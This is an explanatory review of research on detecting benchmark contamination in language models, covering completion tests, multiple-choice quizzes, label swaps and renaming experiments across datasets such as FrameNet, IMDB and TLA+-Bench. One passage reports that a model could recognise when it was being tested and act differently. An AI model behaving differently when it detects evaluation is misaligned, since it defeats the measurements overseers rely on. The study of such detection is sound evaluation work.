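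The film-review dataset IMDB supplies much more convincing evidence of memorisation. Given the first few sentences of a review of the cartoon *Bromwell High*, GPT-4 reproduced the rest word for word under the guided instruction, including a line of dialogue about sacking a teacher, and no general skill explains such a match. Under the general instruction, it wrote a bland review of its own from the same opening sentences. The guided instruction clearly helped to bring out memorised text, but it both named the dataset and demanded an exact copy, so either could have been responsible. Golchin and Surdeanu did not report results for a prompt that demanded an exact copy from "a dataset" without naming it, which would have separated the two effects.

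### A model contaminated on purpose

To confirm that copying reveals exposure, Golchin and Surdeanu further trained three separate copies of GPT-3.5, one each on 100 training items from RTE, XSum and AG News (a set of news articles). Each model then produced at least one exact match under the guided instruction. Given a sentence about Jupiter's small moons, for example, the original GPT-3.5 wrote a long paraphrase, while the model trained on RTE wrote the hidden sentence, "Jupiter has twelve moons."

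The experiment shows that exposure can lead to copying, but it was almost bound to favour a prompt containing the name, because every training item began with a sentence naming its dataset and split in much the same words as the guided instruction. Golchin and Surdeanu considered this the minimum information an item would carry on the web. That is plausible for a page that hosts the dataset, but the BBC articles behind XSum predate the dataset and do not mention it. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) add in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that a developer who deliberately trains on test items can easily remove such names.

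Golchin and Surdeanu also report no results for these models under the general instruction. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the models needed the dataset name to reproduce the items, even after training that paired the name with every item.

### From completion to recognition: the Data Contamination Quiz

Golchin and Surdeanu later replaced completion with a multiple-choice test, because a model may recognise a text that it can't or won't reproduce. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2025) gives the model a real item, three versions in which GPT-4 has swapped some words for synonyms, and the option "none of these", and asks it to pick the original.

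Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the procedure begins with a quiz that contains only altered versions. On the training split of AG News, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times out of 100, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never. The tester then puts the real items in each neglected position in turn. GPT-4 picked them 88 times in position B, 80 in C and 75 in D. The highest figure, 88%, is the upper estimate of contamination.

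The lower estimate corrects for lucky choices with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of real items that the model picked, and p_e is the share of times it picked the same position when no real item was there. On the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, GPT-4 picked the real item 44% of the time when it was in a position that the model otherwise chose 2% of the time. The lower estimate is therefore 0.42/0.98, or about 43%.

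The quiz did far better than completion on models known to have trained on the test items. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets released in 2023, after both models' original training data ended. Guided completion, tested on 100 of those items, found a match for at most one. The quiz's upper estimates of contamination ranged from 70% to 87% for the items used in training and from 2% to 5% for items the models had not trained on.

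This result is a serious problem for any test that relies on a dataset's name. The training text and the guided prompt again both named the dataset and split, yet the prompt elicited at most 1% of the memorised or half-memorised items. The earlier contaminated models had each produced at least one exact copy, so completion can reveal exposure but can't estimate its extent.

On the original seven datasets, the two methods often disagree. The experts in the first study found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised the test split of Yelp, a set of business reviews, or of SAMSum, a set of summarised chats. The quiz gave contamination estimates of up to 80% for Yelp and up to 77% for SAMSum. The completion method may have missed contamination, or the quiz may overestimate it.

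Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, suspect that the quiz exaggerates contamination. Swapping in synonyms often makes a text less natural, so a model could pick the original because it reads better. The low scores on unexposed items are good evidence against this for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but a stronger model might be better at noticing awkward wording. Samuel and colleagues found high quiz accuracy on most benchmarks, up to 91% for Claude 3 on mathematics problems. But their version offered only the original and three altered texts, with no option to reject all four, so a model that remembers nothing has to guess and may well choose the most fluent.

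*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, notes that the standard quiz prompt also gives the dataset's name and split. The study found negligible contamination, but advised caution because its own dataset had no established name for a model to recognise.

### Refusals to reproduce text

Completion tests on commercial models also became harder to interpret as developers changed how the models respond. Golchin and Surdeanu found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed items from a classification dataset, while the November 2023 version often declined to. They attribute this to new safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In their example, both versions could still identify the original item in the quiz, where the answer is a single letter.

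Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, had the same problem with news articles. They took 100 articles that the New York Times had cited in its lawsuit against OpenAI as examples of text that GPT-4 reproduced almost verbatim. By May 2024 the model no longer reproduced them exactly, probably because of further training or filters on its output. They tried to tell these articles from newer CNN ones by measuring how much GPT-4's continuations overlapped with the real text. Only 46.7% of the articles they flagged were from the Times, slightly worse than chance.

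Refusals are a particular problem when comparing guided and general instructions, because only the guided instruction requests a copy. If a model refuses that request but writes a plausible ending under the general instruction, the guided score can be lower even when the model has memorised the whole dataset. The FrameNet test largely avoids this problem, since a copyright filter would not block a frame name.

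### Missed contamination and small samples

Samuel and colleagues compared five detection methods, including guided completion and their version of the quiz. Across 390 guided completions by GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, they found one exact match and one near-exact match. They used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the same procedure as Golchin and Surdeanu. The earlier study had flagged both parts of AG News and the training part of IMDB, but Samuel and colleagues found no matches in any of them.

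The sample size may explain this. When Golchin and Surdeanu later ran guided completion on 100 items from AG News's test split, GPT-4 matched 3% of them. At that rate, a random sample of ten would contain at least one match only about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26), so two testers who each drew ten items could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

Samuel and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on known shares of six benchmarks. None of the five methods tracked the amount of exposure. After training on all the test questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the model still completed none of the ten sampled items, and its quiz accuracy rose only from 29% to 33%. After the model trained on a quarter of GSM8K's training set, its quiz accuracy on that set fell from 60% to 37%. Across all their experiments, the correlation between the results of guided completion and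 the quiz was −0.07.

These results look very different from the quiz's success on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and differences in the training text are a likely reason. Golchin and Surdeanu used whole, unaltered items. Samuel and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with step-by-step solutions written by a model, as developers often do when preparing training data. Training on such data may help a model answer the questions without enabling it to recite the original items.

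Rewording the test items can also hide a model's exposure to them. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math, an open mathematics model, the first 40% of each problem and used plain completion. When the contaminating text was a paraphrase of GSM8K, the best ROUGE-L overlap among 16 attempts averaged 0.21, compared with 0.55 for the original wording. Translation can have the same effect. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) adapted guided prompting to ask for a missing answer option. The results were too low and too similar to show which models had trained on translated test questions.

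### False alarms and completion without a name

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) shows that models can exactly complete problems they have not memorised. Anand gave seven open models the opening of mathematics problems as plain text, with no dataset name or instruction. The problems included those from the 2026 AIME, an American school competition held too late for any of the models to have trained on it. With the last fifth of each problem missing, 6.2% of completions still matched exactly. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. With 40% or more of the text missing, no completions matched exactly.

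On MATH-500, an older benchmark, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached a ROUGE-L of at least 0.75 on 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words left to write, compared with 5.5% of problems with 25 or more words left. Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words, but the WNLI sentence about the cat has six.

Anand also gives the same item to models from other families as a control. If they all complete it, the ending is probably predictable, but if only one does, that model has probably memorised it. On MATH-500, this control removed most of the flags for six of the seven models but left a clear signal for the Qwen2.5 models. It needs no dataset name, and it helps rule out the kind of guessable endings that inflated the WNLI scores.

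Anand also cites an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. Again, the prompt did not include a dataset name.

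## Cues that remain when the name is gone

The MATH-500 completions show that the wording of a benchmark item can prompt a model to recall memorised text without the benchmark's name. If that happens in a name-removal test, the score can stay the same even though the model relies on memory both with and without the name.

A little arithmetic shows how much recall a level score could hide. Suppose that recall adds r points to the score when it operates on every item, and that the full prompt always triggers it. Once the name has gone, the other cues trigger it on a share c of the items. Removing the name then lowers the score by

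fall = r × (1 − c)

A fall of one point could mean that recall added one point to the score and depended entirely on the name (r = 1, c = 0). It could also mean that recall added 20 points and the other cues still triggered it on 95% of the items (r = 20, c = 0.95). The test measures only the product r(1 − c), so a tester who doesn't know c can't work out r.

### What the shorter FrameNet prompt still contains

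When Yano and colleagues deleted "FrameNet", their demonstrations still showed the model frame names such as Text_creation and Change_posture.

The label names are probably the strongest remaining cue. Some are ordinary descriptions, such as "Wearing" for wearing a nightcap, but few English speakers would come up with "Change_posture" for kneeling. A model that had memorised FrameNet's inventory could connect that label with the others in it.

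The answer format, with one capital letter and an underscore between words, could still be a cue even if the tester invented new names for the frames.

The *sentences* contain clues to their origin too. Two of the three demonstrations that Yano and colleagues print as an illustration have a space before the full stop ("leaned towards Lucien ."), which is common in processed corpora and rare in ordinary writing. The test sentences also come from FrameNet, and some of them are on the web next to their labels.

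*Definitions* do not appear in these prompts, but many annotation tasks include them in the prompt as part of the guidelines. A definition copied word for word identifies its source far more precisely than a name does, especially if it contains an oddity such as PreMOn's "This frames describes".

To find out whether a model uses a cue, a researcher has to change the cue and see whether the answers change. Some of the most thorough experiments of this kind come from political science.

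### Generic and swapped labels

Political scientists often classify texts with a *codebook*, a document that defines each category and gives rules for difficult cases. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2026) tested whether language models apply these definitions or rely on the category names. They used BFRS, a dataset that covers political violence in Pakistan and has 12 categories, such as RIOT and ASSASSINATION.

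The *generic-label test* replaced each name with a placeholder such as LABEL_1 and kept the definitions. The *swapped-label test* kept the real names but attached each to a different definition. A model that relied only on the definitions would do as well in both tests as with the original codebook. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, two small open models, did worse in both.

They also removed parts of the codebook to see what each contributed. They scored the results with weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each category, then averages the category scores, giving more weight to common categories. Mistral scored 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.29 with only the names, and 0.20 with only the names and definitions, so adding just the definitions to the names lowered its score.

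These results probably don't come from memory of BFRS. Halterman and Keith report in their 2024 preprint that the dataset was not available online and that its creators supplied it directly. The texts were the annotators' short summaries, because the original news stories were unobtainable. An article about the dataset has been public since 2015, so a model's training data may include a description of it, but is unlikely to include the labelled items. "Riot" and "assassination" are ordinary English words, and a model can match them to a news summary by their usual meaning, without any memory of the dataset.

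Mistral's mistakes on the study's two other datasets support the same conclusion. It gave the label RALLY to a news story whose first sentence contained the word "rally", although the text fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. It also labelled a sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category. A model reciting the datasets' labels would be less likely to make these errors.

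FrameNet's label "Losing" has a meaning that differs from the ordinary one. Someone who knew only English might well choose it for the medal lost by .02 points, which FrameNet puts under Finish_competition. A model that applied the labels correctly without definitions would therefore show some familiarity with FrameNet's conventions, whereas using "riot" correctly doesn't show familiarity with those of BFRS.

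He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, ran similar tests on political events, with 15 categories and four open models of seven to nine billion parameters. Their codebook gives different labels to cases that share most of their wording. An activist's announcement of a hunger strike against the security forces is labelled THREATEN, carrying out the strike is PROTEST, and ending it after negotiations is YIELD.

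With a short codebook, the models' average accuracy was 0.612 under the original names, and their weighted F1 was 0.566 with placeholders. With demonstrations and no definitions, the corresponding figures were 0.454 and 0.152. Comparing accuracy with F1 is rough, but much of the models' performance with the codebook evidently came from the definitions. When He and colleagues swapped the names, weighted F1 against the new mapping was between 0.064 and 0.191 for every kind of prompt.

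The swapped-label scores are hard to interpret because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, the instruction and some definitions still used the original names. A model might have followed those references instead of a name's familiar meaning. It is easy to leave such cues in a prompt, even in an experiment designed to change the labels.

### Reassigned definitions

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the swapped-label test by recording what the models did when they failed to follow the new definitions. The study used BFRS, CCC (news reports of protests in the United States) and sentences from party manifestos.

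In each rearrangement, every definition moved to a different label, along with its clarifications and examples. Suppose the definition of a riot, a violent clash between two sizeable groups, now appears under TERRORISM. A model that labels a report of a clash between rival student groups TERRORISM has followed the new definition, while one that labels it RIOT has kept the original mapping. A model could also give another valid label or an invalid answer.

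Mishra and colleagues made ten rearrangements per dataset and ran Mistral-7B on 1,000 texts under each. The table shows the average percentages and the share that would match the new definition if the model picked a label at random.

| Dataset | Labels | New definition | Original mapping | Other label | Invalid | Random match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 8 | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 | 12.5 |
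| BFRS | 12 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Manifesto | 49 | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 | 2.0 |

Mistral followed the new definitions about as often as random guessing would. It kept the original mapping more often on all three datasets, but about 64% of the CCC texts have the label PROTEST, so a model that always answered PROTEST would have matched the original mapping there more often than Mistral did. On BFRS, almost two thirds of the answers matched neither mapping, so the contradictory definitions must have affected Mistral, even though they rarely led it to the intended label.

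A much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, also favoured the original mapping in a smaller test with 200 texts per dataset and one rearrangement. On CCC, it kept the original mapping for 57.0% of the texts and followed the new definitions for 24.5%. The corresponding figures were 45.0% and 24.5% on BFRS, and 49.5% and 0% on the manifesto sentences.

Mishra and colleagues say that a match with the original mapping does not reveal its cause, which could be the ordinary meaning of a word like "riot", memory of the dataset, or both. The result matters for name-removal tests because label names can steer a model's answers even against explicit instructions. If a tester deletes the dataset's name but leaves its labels, a strong influence on the answers remains, whether or not it works through memory.

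### Relabelled demonstrations

Demonstrations can be even stronger cues. Mishra and colleagues gave the models the labelled examples most similar to each test text, then swapped two of the labels in those examples, such as PROTEST and RALLY in CCC, without changing the texts. They counted how many answers changed from one of the two labels to the other.

With only the demonstrations in the prompt, Mistral changed 64% of these answers on CCC and 70% on BFRS, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama changed 69% and 89%. When the prompt also included the original codebook, Llama changed 20% on CCC but still changed 79% on BFRS, so correct definitions did not reliably override a few wrongly labelled examples.

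Relabelling the demonstrations could also make a model apply definitions it would otherwise ignore. When every definition had a new label but the demonstrations kept the old ones, Mistral's weighted F1 against the new mapping was between 0.021 and 0.025 on the three test sets. When the demonstrations used the new labels too, it rose to between 0.485 and 0.704.

Much of the benefit of such demonstrations requires no language model. Mishra and colleagues tried a rule that gives each text the most common label among the examples most similar to it. This recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement that demonstrations gave Mistral on BFRS and the manifestos. A high score with well-chosen demonstrations can therefore come from the prompt itself, without recall or the dataset's name.

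The random demonstrations that Yano and colleagues used were mostly unrelated to the test sentence and could not supply its answer in this way, but they still showed the model real FrameNet labels.

### Why fine-tuning makes the name redundant

The word "FrameNet" is the same in every prompt, so it can't help a model distinguish losing a contest from losing a wallet. At most it can prepare the model to sort sentences by frame, and fine-tuning on labelled sentences does that directly.

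Imagine two models, one that had memorised FrameNet before the experiment and one that had never encountered it. After fine-tuning on 27,536 labelled examples, neither would have much use for the name, and removing it would barely change either score:

P(little change | memorised) ≈ P(little change | not memorised)

The changes that Yano and colleagues found after fine-tuning were all under one point. Changes this small are about equally likely whether or not the models had memorised FrameNet, so they are almost no evidence either way.

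Mishra and colleagues found some evidence that fine-tuning builds a resource's mapping into a model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama on each of their three datasets, using between 4,710 and 20,978 examples, and repeated the test with reassigned definitions. Agreement with the original mapping rose in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the new definitions fell for both models on CCC and rose reliably only for Llama on the manifestos, by 2.0 points. Scores under the unaltered codebook improved in all six cases.

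The fine-tuned models thus relied even more on what they had learned when the prompt contradicted it. The parallel isn't exact, because these models had learned to produce labels, while Yano and colleagues' models learned only which sentences belong together. But if whole definitions have so little influence after fine-tuning, a single constant word is unlikely to have much.

### Recognition without a name

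The test items are the hardest cue to remove because the test needs them. The best-controlled evidence that items can reveal their source comes from work on languages rather than benchmarks. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) gave models English sentences with translations into an unnamed language and asked about its grammar, for example whether numerals come before or after nouns. They tested whether the models inferred the answer from the sentences or recognised the language and relied on what they had learned about it in training.

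From 16 sentence pairs, Gemma 4 correctly named 66% of the 195 languages, Qwen3.6 59% and GPT-5.6 Luna 80%. Gemma and Qwen also named languages without being asked while answering the grammar questions about languages in Latin script. Gemma named a specific language in 36% to 40% of its outputs and Qwen in 57% to 63%, and the names were mostly correct.

Zhang and colleagues also ran, in effect, the reverse of a name-removal test by adding the language's name to a prompt with 128 sentence pairs. Gemma's accuracy rose by 0.06 percentage points and Qwen's fell by 1.0. These small changes do not rule out that the models were using stored knowledge of the languages. GPT-5.6 Luna got 82.6% of the answers right from the name alone and 80.6% from 16 sentence pairs without the name. Mixing up the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences made almost no difference to any of the models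 with up to 128 pairs. The foreign text seems to have served mainly to identify the language.

Zhang and colleagues had to encipher the text to hide the languages. A simple cipher that exchanged letters within each alphabet left the accents in place, and Qwen still named between three and nine languages per run. A more thorough cipher reduced recognition to zero for Gemma, under 1% for Qwen and 3% to 4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Accuracy then depended on whether the translations matched, as expected if the models were using them.

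The comparison with FrameNet is limited because every sentence in Hausa is recognisably Hausa, while a sentence from FrameNet is ordinary English that could have come from anywhere. Models have also seen far more text in most of these languages than they have seen about FrameNet. The sentences helped Gemma slightly more with languages it could not name than with those it could, by 7.1 points against 5.3, perhaps because it recognised a language's family or region. Recognition is therefore hard to rule out, since a model that can't name its source may still have useful information about it.

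*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) offers more direct evidence about datasets. Zhang and Coston asked models to write prediction code from a description of the problem, a list of variables and ten example rows. Although they had renamed the columns and altered the values, a name matching the data's source appeared in 276 of 1,050 responses about healthcare (26.3%), compared with 17 of 1,050 (1.6%) for a dataset on employment. Some of the matches may refer to related studies, and a model could also recognise a dataset without mentioning it. The large difference between the two rates suggests that a general recognition rate would be of little use to someone testing with a different dataset.

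*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for a benchmark's name. A language model estimated how accurate various AI systems would be on a benchmark, given sample questions but not the benchmark's name. Adding the name barely changed the error. The sample questions may already have revealed the benchmark, or its identity may matter little for such estimates. Without the name, provider and release date of the system being judged, however, the estimates were almost as poor as a constant guess.

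Recognising a particular benchmark is different from recognising that a prompt is a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified whether a test concerned safety or capability 84% of the time when the prompt did not say that it was an evaluation. A model could do this from the style of the questions without having seen any of them before.

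### How far the FrameNet conclusions reach

Yano and colleagues conclude that FrameNet information does not leak through the term "FrameNet" when the model has demonstrations or fine-tuning. This narrow conclusion holds even if other cues in the prompt give the model access to the same knowledge, because it concerns only what the term adds. The experiment could also detect an effect, since deleting the term lowered the untrained Llama's score by 19.6 points. With demonstrations, the scores were close to 60 and had plenty of room to fall, but they hardly changed. Anyone who uses the method with labelled examples can leave the term out and lose almost nothing.

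Individual answers can change even when the overall score barely moves. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their detailed codebook, 21.2% of the predictions changed, but accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625. Yano and colleagues report only F-scores, so the term may have improved the grouping of some sentences and worsened that of others. This would not undermine a claim about overall performance, but the models would have responded to the term more than the scores suggest.

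The wider conclusion, that a model could do well even if its original training data contained nothing about FrameNet, also depends on assuming that no other cue led the models to use knowledge of FrameNet from that data. This conclusion has more support for fine-tuning than for demonstrations. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral's score on BFRS from 0.53 to 0.82 by fine-tuning it on 20,978 examples, although the model had probably never seen that dataset. Labelled examples can evidently produce a large gain without earlier exposure to the annotations. But those examples covered only 12 categories, so the result is weak evidence about the FrameNet frames that were missing from the fine-tuning data.

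The evidence on demonstrations is much weaker. When Mishra and colleagues added eight random examples to the manifesto task, which has 49 categories, the scores hardly changed, going from 0.404 to 0.396 for Mistral and from 0.485 to 0.490 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On FrameNet, which has far more categories, twenty random examples doubled the smaller Llama's one-step score. One difference is that the manifesto prompt already contained the label names and stated the form of the answer, so random examples had little to add. The wider conclusion assumes that the FrameNet examples helped only by showing the format, but they also supplied the only labels the model saw.

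Yano and colleagues recommend writing roughly twenty examples for languages that have little or no annotated data. That advice could be sound even if the wider conclusion is false, because a model might apply what it has memorised of the English FrameNet to another language.

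## Replacing every identifying name, and why scores then fall

A prompt without the word "FrameNet" can still contain the resource's label names, which may trigger the same stored knowledge. A stronger test replaces every identifying name in the task. Testers usually do this by *consistent renaming*, which gives each name a single replacement throughout. If "Losing" became "Category_7" in the definitions, demonstrations and answer key, a model could still learn from the prompt which sentences belong to Category_7, but that label would not have been in its training data.

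Each identifier's new name has to be the same everywhere it appears. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) contrasts consistent renaming, which preserves what the program does, with scrambling, which picks a random name for each occurrence. A scrambled program may store a value under one name and look it up under another, so a lower score is weak evidence that the model relied on memory, because scrambling has also destroyed the program's logic.

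Researchers who use consistent renaming to test for memorisation assume that the new names leave the task just as hard for a model that has never seen it. Any fall in score would then come from the model no longer recalling its training data. Experiments in mathematics, planning and programming show that this assumption is often wrong.

### Equations without their names

*LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the steepest falls. The study tests whether language models can work out the equations that govern a system from measurements of it. The researchers gave the model Qwen3-32B 100 rounds per system. In each round, it received its best equation so far and that equation's error, then proposed new equations. The model exactly recovered 17 of the 63 systems in the ODEBench benchmark when given the usual names for the systems and their variables, but only 2 when given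 generic labels such as x₀ and x₁ and no terms from the relevant science.

Abhyankar and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of recall, which is plausible because many of these systems are textbook examples. But a name also helps someone who doesn't remember the equation. A chemist who knows that the data describe a reaction can guess which kinds of terms to try first. The fall in scores therefore reflects both memory of particular equations and general scientific knowledge. Even a memorised equation could have come from a textbook instead of the benchmark.

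The systems could still be solved without their names. The full LLM-ACES method, which combines a language model with equation-fitting software and collects extra measurements, always uses generic labels. With the same Qwen model, it recovered the correct form of 69.2% of the equations in each ODEBench system, on average.

### When a name is part of the question

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) is about privacy, but its experiment amounts to a large renaming test. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues ran five models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks. An automatic tool replaced names and other details with numbered placeholders, so "London" became LOC-1 throughout a text. Before grading, the researchers put the original names back into the models' answers. The table gives three models' scores before and after the replacement.

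| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (questions about retrieved documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| MMLU-PRO (academic and professional knowledge) | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

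The number of names in the input doesn't explain why some scores fall more than others. An average RGB input contains 79 names and an average MUSR input 67, yet only the RGB scores collapsed. Across all eleven benchmarks, Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of names and the size of the fall.

Individual questions are more informative, because they show that a model can do worse after the replacement without having memorised the originals. In a question about what happens in a solar eclipse, the tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with placeholders, and the model chose the wrong answer, that LOC-1's shadow falls on LOC-2. Another question gives the price of a euro as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today and asks which currency has gained value. The tool replaced both prices, which made the question unanswerable.

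Some score gains are equally uninformative. In one medical question, the tool replaced three of the four answer options with placeholders and changed the patient's wife to "Azalea Kahler". The model leaned towards option A, the only option left intact, and received full marks, although the reference answer printed beside it is C.

Four of the five models scored higher on TruthfulQA once the names were replaced, and GPT-4o mini scored one point lower. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names in these questions trigger false associations that the models picked up in training. If so, recall was lowering the scores. The name-removal test relies on the assumption that recall raises scores, but a score could also stay level because the model lost helpful and harmful recall in equal measure.

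Names can also mislead a model that hasn't memorised the benchmark. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), models had to recognise which algorithm a piece of code implements. When names were replaced with random ones, recall fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, but overall F1 scores rose by 3 to 10 points, possibly because the models could no longer mistake a function for a sorting algorithm just because it was named "sort".

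Deußer and colleagues also showed why each name needs its own consistent placeholder. On MUSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders but only 0.52 when the same marker replaced every name, which makes it hard to tell the characters apart and reason about the story.

### Falls on problems that nobody had seen

New problems can be used to measure how much renaming lowers scores when a model has no memorised answers. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 planning problems, such as finding a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. They then replaced the name of every action, object and relation with a random string. The renaming makes no difference to conventional planning software, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems instead of 245, GPT-5 solved 152 instead of 205, and DeepSeek-R1 solved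 93 instead of 157.

The models can't have memorised solutions to these problems, though they may have learned strategies for the puzzles they are based on. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzles from their structure alone, including Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. After the names were replaced, it solved seven fewer problems in total across those four puzzles, and seven fewer across the four it never recognised. Failing to recognise a puzzle was evidently not the main reason for its lower score.

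*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to similar problems, replacing the names of objects but keeping those of actions. Its reason is that a model given meaningless action names would be manipulating symbols instead of planning in natural language.

Another approach is to compare older tasks with newer ones. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had models fix bugs in Java code before and after the code was rewritten. The rewriting replaced names with synonyms and changed the structure without changing what the code does, for example by turning one kind of loop into another. On Defects4J, an older and widely used collection of bugs, all seven models' success rates fell by 4 to 16 percentage points. On bugs from 2023, which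 the models were less likely to have seen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did slightly better after the rewriting, while GPT-4o mini's success rate fell by 8.7 points.

This pattern fits memorisation, as does the finding that four open models' scores fell most on the code they found most predictable. But De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed in at least one of ten attempts at the original code. Some of those fixes were probably lucky, and a model would often fail to repeat them even on identical code, so the selection could explain part of each fall. Scores on the newer bugs, which were selected in the same way, did not fall consistently, but there were only 15 to 37 of these bugs per model. Renaming alone also rarely lowered scores, and for most models it mattered only when combined with changes to the code's structure.

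### Old answers to new questions

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested for memorisation more directly. They had models read a program and predict its output. In some versions they replaced the names with strings of look-alike characters, and in others with misleading names, such as compute_max for a function that adds numbers. In a separate check, they changed the inputs so that the correct outputs changed as well. They then counted how often a model still gave the output from the published benchmark, an error that is hard to explain without memorisation.

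The table shows results for LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Accuracy is the percentage of correct predictions on the original inputs, and the last column counts how often a model gave an old output for a new input.

| Model | Names | Accuracy | Old outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 82.9 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Look-alike | 68.7 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Misleading | 82.3 | 2 |
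| Llama 4 Maverick | Original | 80.2 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Look-alike | 56.4 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Misleading | 75.5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Original | 99.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Look-alike | 91.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Misleading | 97.2 | 0 |

Le and colleagues conclude that names trigger memorised outputs, and the counts of old outputs for GPT-4o and Llama support this. But the falls in accuracy are a poor measure of this effect. Misleading names removed most of GPT-4o's old outputs and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points, while look-alike names removed fewer of them and lowered its accuracy by 14.2 points. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 7.5 points with look-alike names, although it never gave an old output under any of these conditions. The most likely explanation is that look-alike names are hard to tell apart.

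Names mattered even more when the task was to summarise a program. GPT-4o recognised one program as a game of Minesweeper when the code contained names such as MinesweeperGame and check_won. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line. Its average score for summaries of this kind fell from 87.3 to 58.7. The model used the names to work out what the program was for, so removing them could lower its score even if it had not memorised the benchmark.

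### A grader that depends on names

Some names have to stay because grading depends on them. In *LOOPSBENCH*, a benchmark of 112 long programming tasks, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed repository names, course identifiers, paper titles and authors to make the sources harder to recognise. They kept the names used by the automatic tests, since a program that used a different name would fail even if it worked. The remaining names and the tasks themselves could still help a model recognise the sources, and Li and colleagues acknowledge a risk of contamination because they used public sources. The removal was a precaution rather than a test of memory, because every reported score comes from the version without the source names.

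If a tester changes a name the grader looks for without telling the model, the score falls for a reason unrelated to memorisation. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) found in *ALIAS* that this had happened in their own renaming test, then measured how much of the fall it explained.

Their tasks use TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave before anyone builds it. Amazon Web Services has reported using it to find subtle bugs in two of its storage and database services. A TLA+ specification lists a system's variables, its possible starting states, the steps that can change the variables, and the properties that must hold. For a clock, the variable could be the hour, each step would advance the hour by one, and a property might require that the hour is always a number from 1 to 12. A program called a model checker then looks for violations of these properties in every state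 that a small version of the system can reach.

Bisharat and colleagues used TLA+-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model reads an English description of a system and writes its specification. The human-written reference specifications come from public repositories, so a model may have trained on them.

In 111 tasks, Bisharat and colleagues replaced the names that each specification's author had chosen, a median of 11 per specification, with random strings. Each string was as long as the name it replaced, because the layout of a TLA+ formula affects its meaning. They made the same changes in the description and in the configuration file, which controls the grading. They then confirmed with the model checker that every renamed reference still worked.

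Many names in the descriptions are also ordinary words, and replacing them blindly turned "Lamport's Bakery algorithm" into "Lamport's Yodacz algorithm". Bisharat and colleagues therefore left most lowercase words alone, along with the names of well-known algorithms such as Paxos, so the renamed tasks still contain cues that could help a model recall a published specification.

One task describes a barrier, a point at which processes wait for one another. Each process moves from state "b0" to state "b1", and when all of them have arrived, they return to "b0" together. The configuration file lists two properties to check, TypeOK and BarrierProperty, but the description mentions neither name. A model that wrote an otherwise correct specification but called the second property NoEarlyExit would fail. In the renamed version, the states are "Sb" and "Ir", and the file lists the properties as Octvcq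 and Bvwcdylhaazalut. No model could guess these property names, whether or not it had memorised the original.

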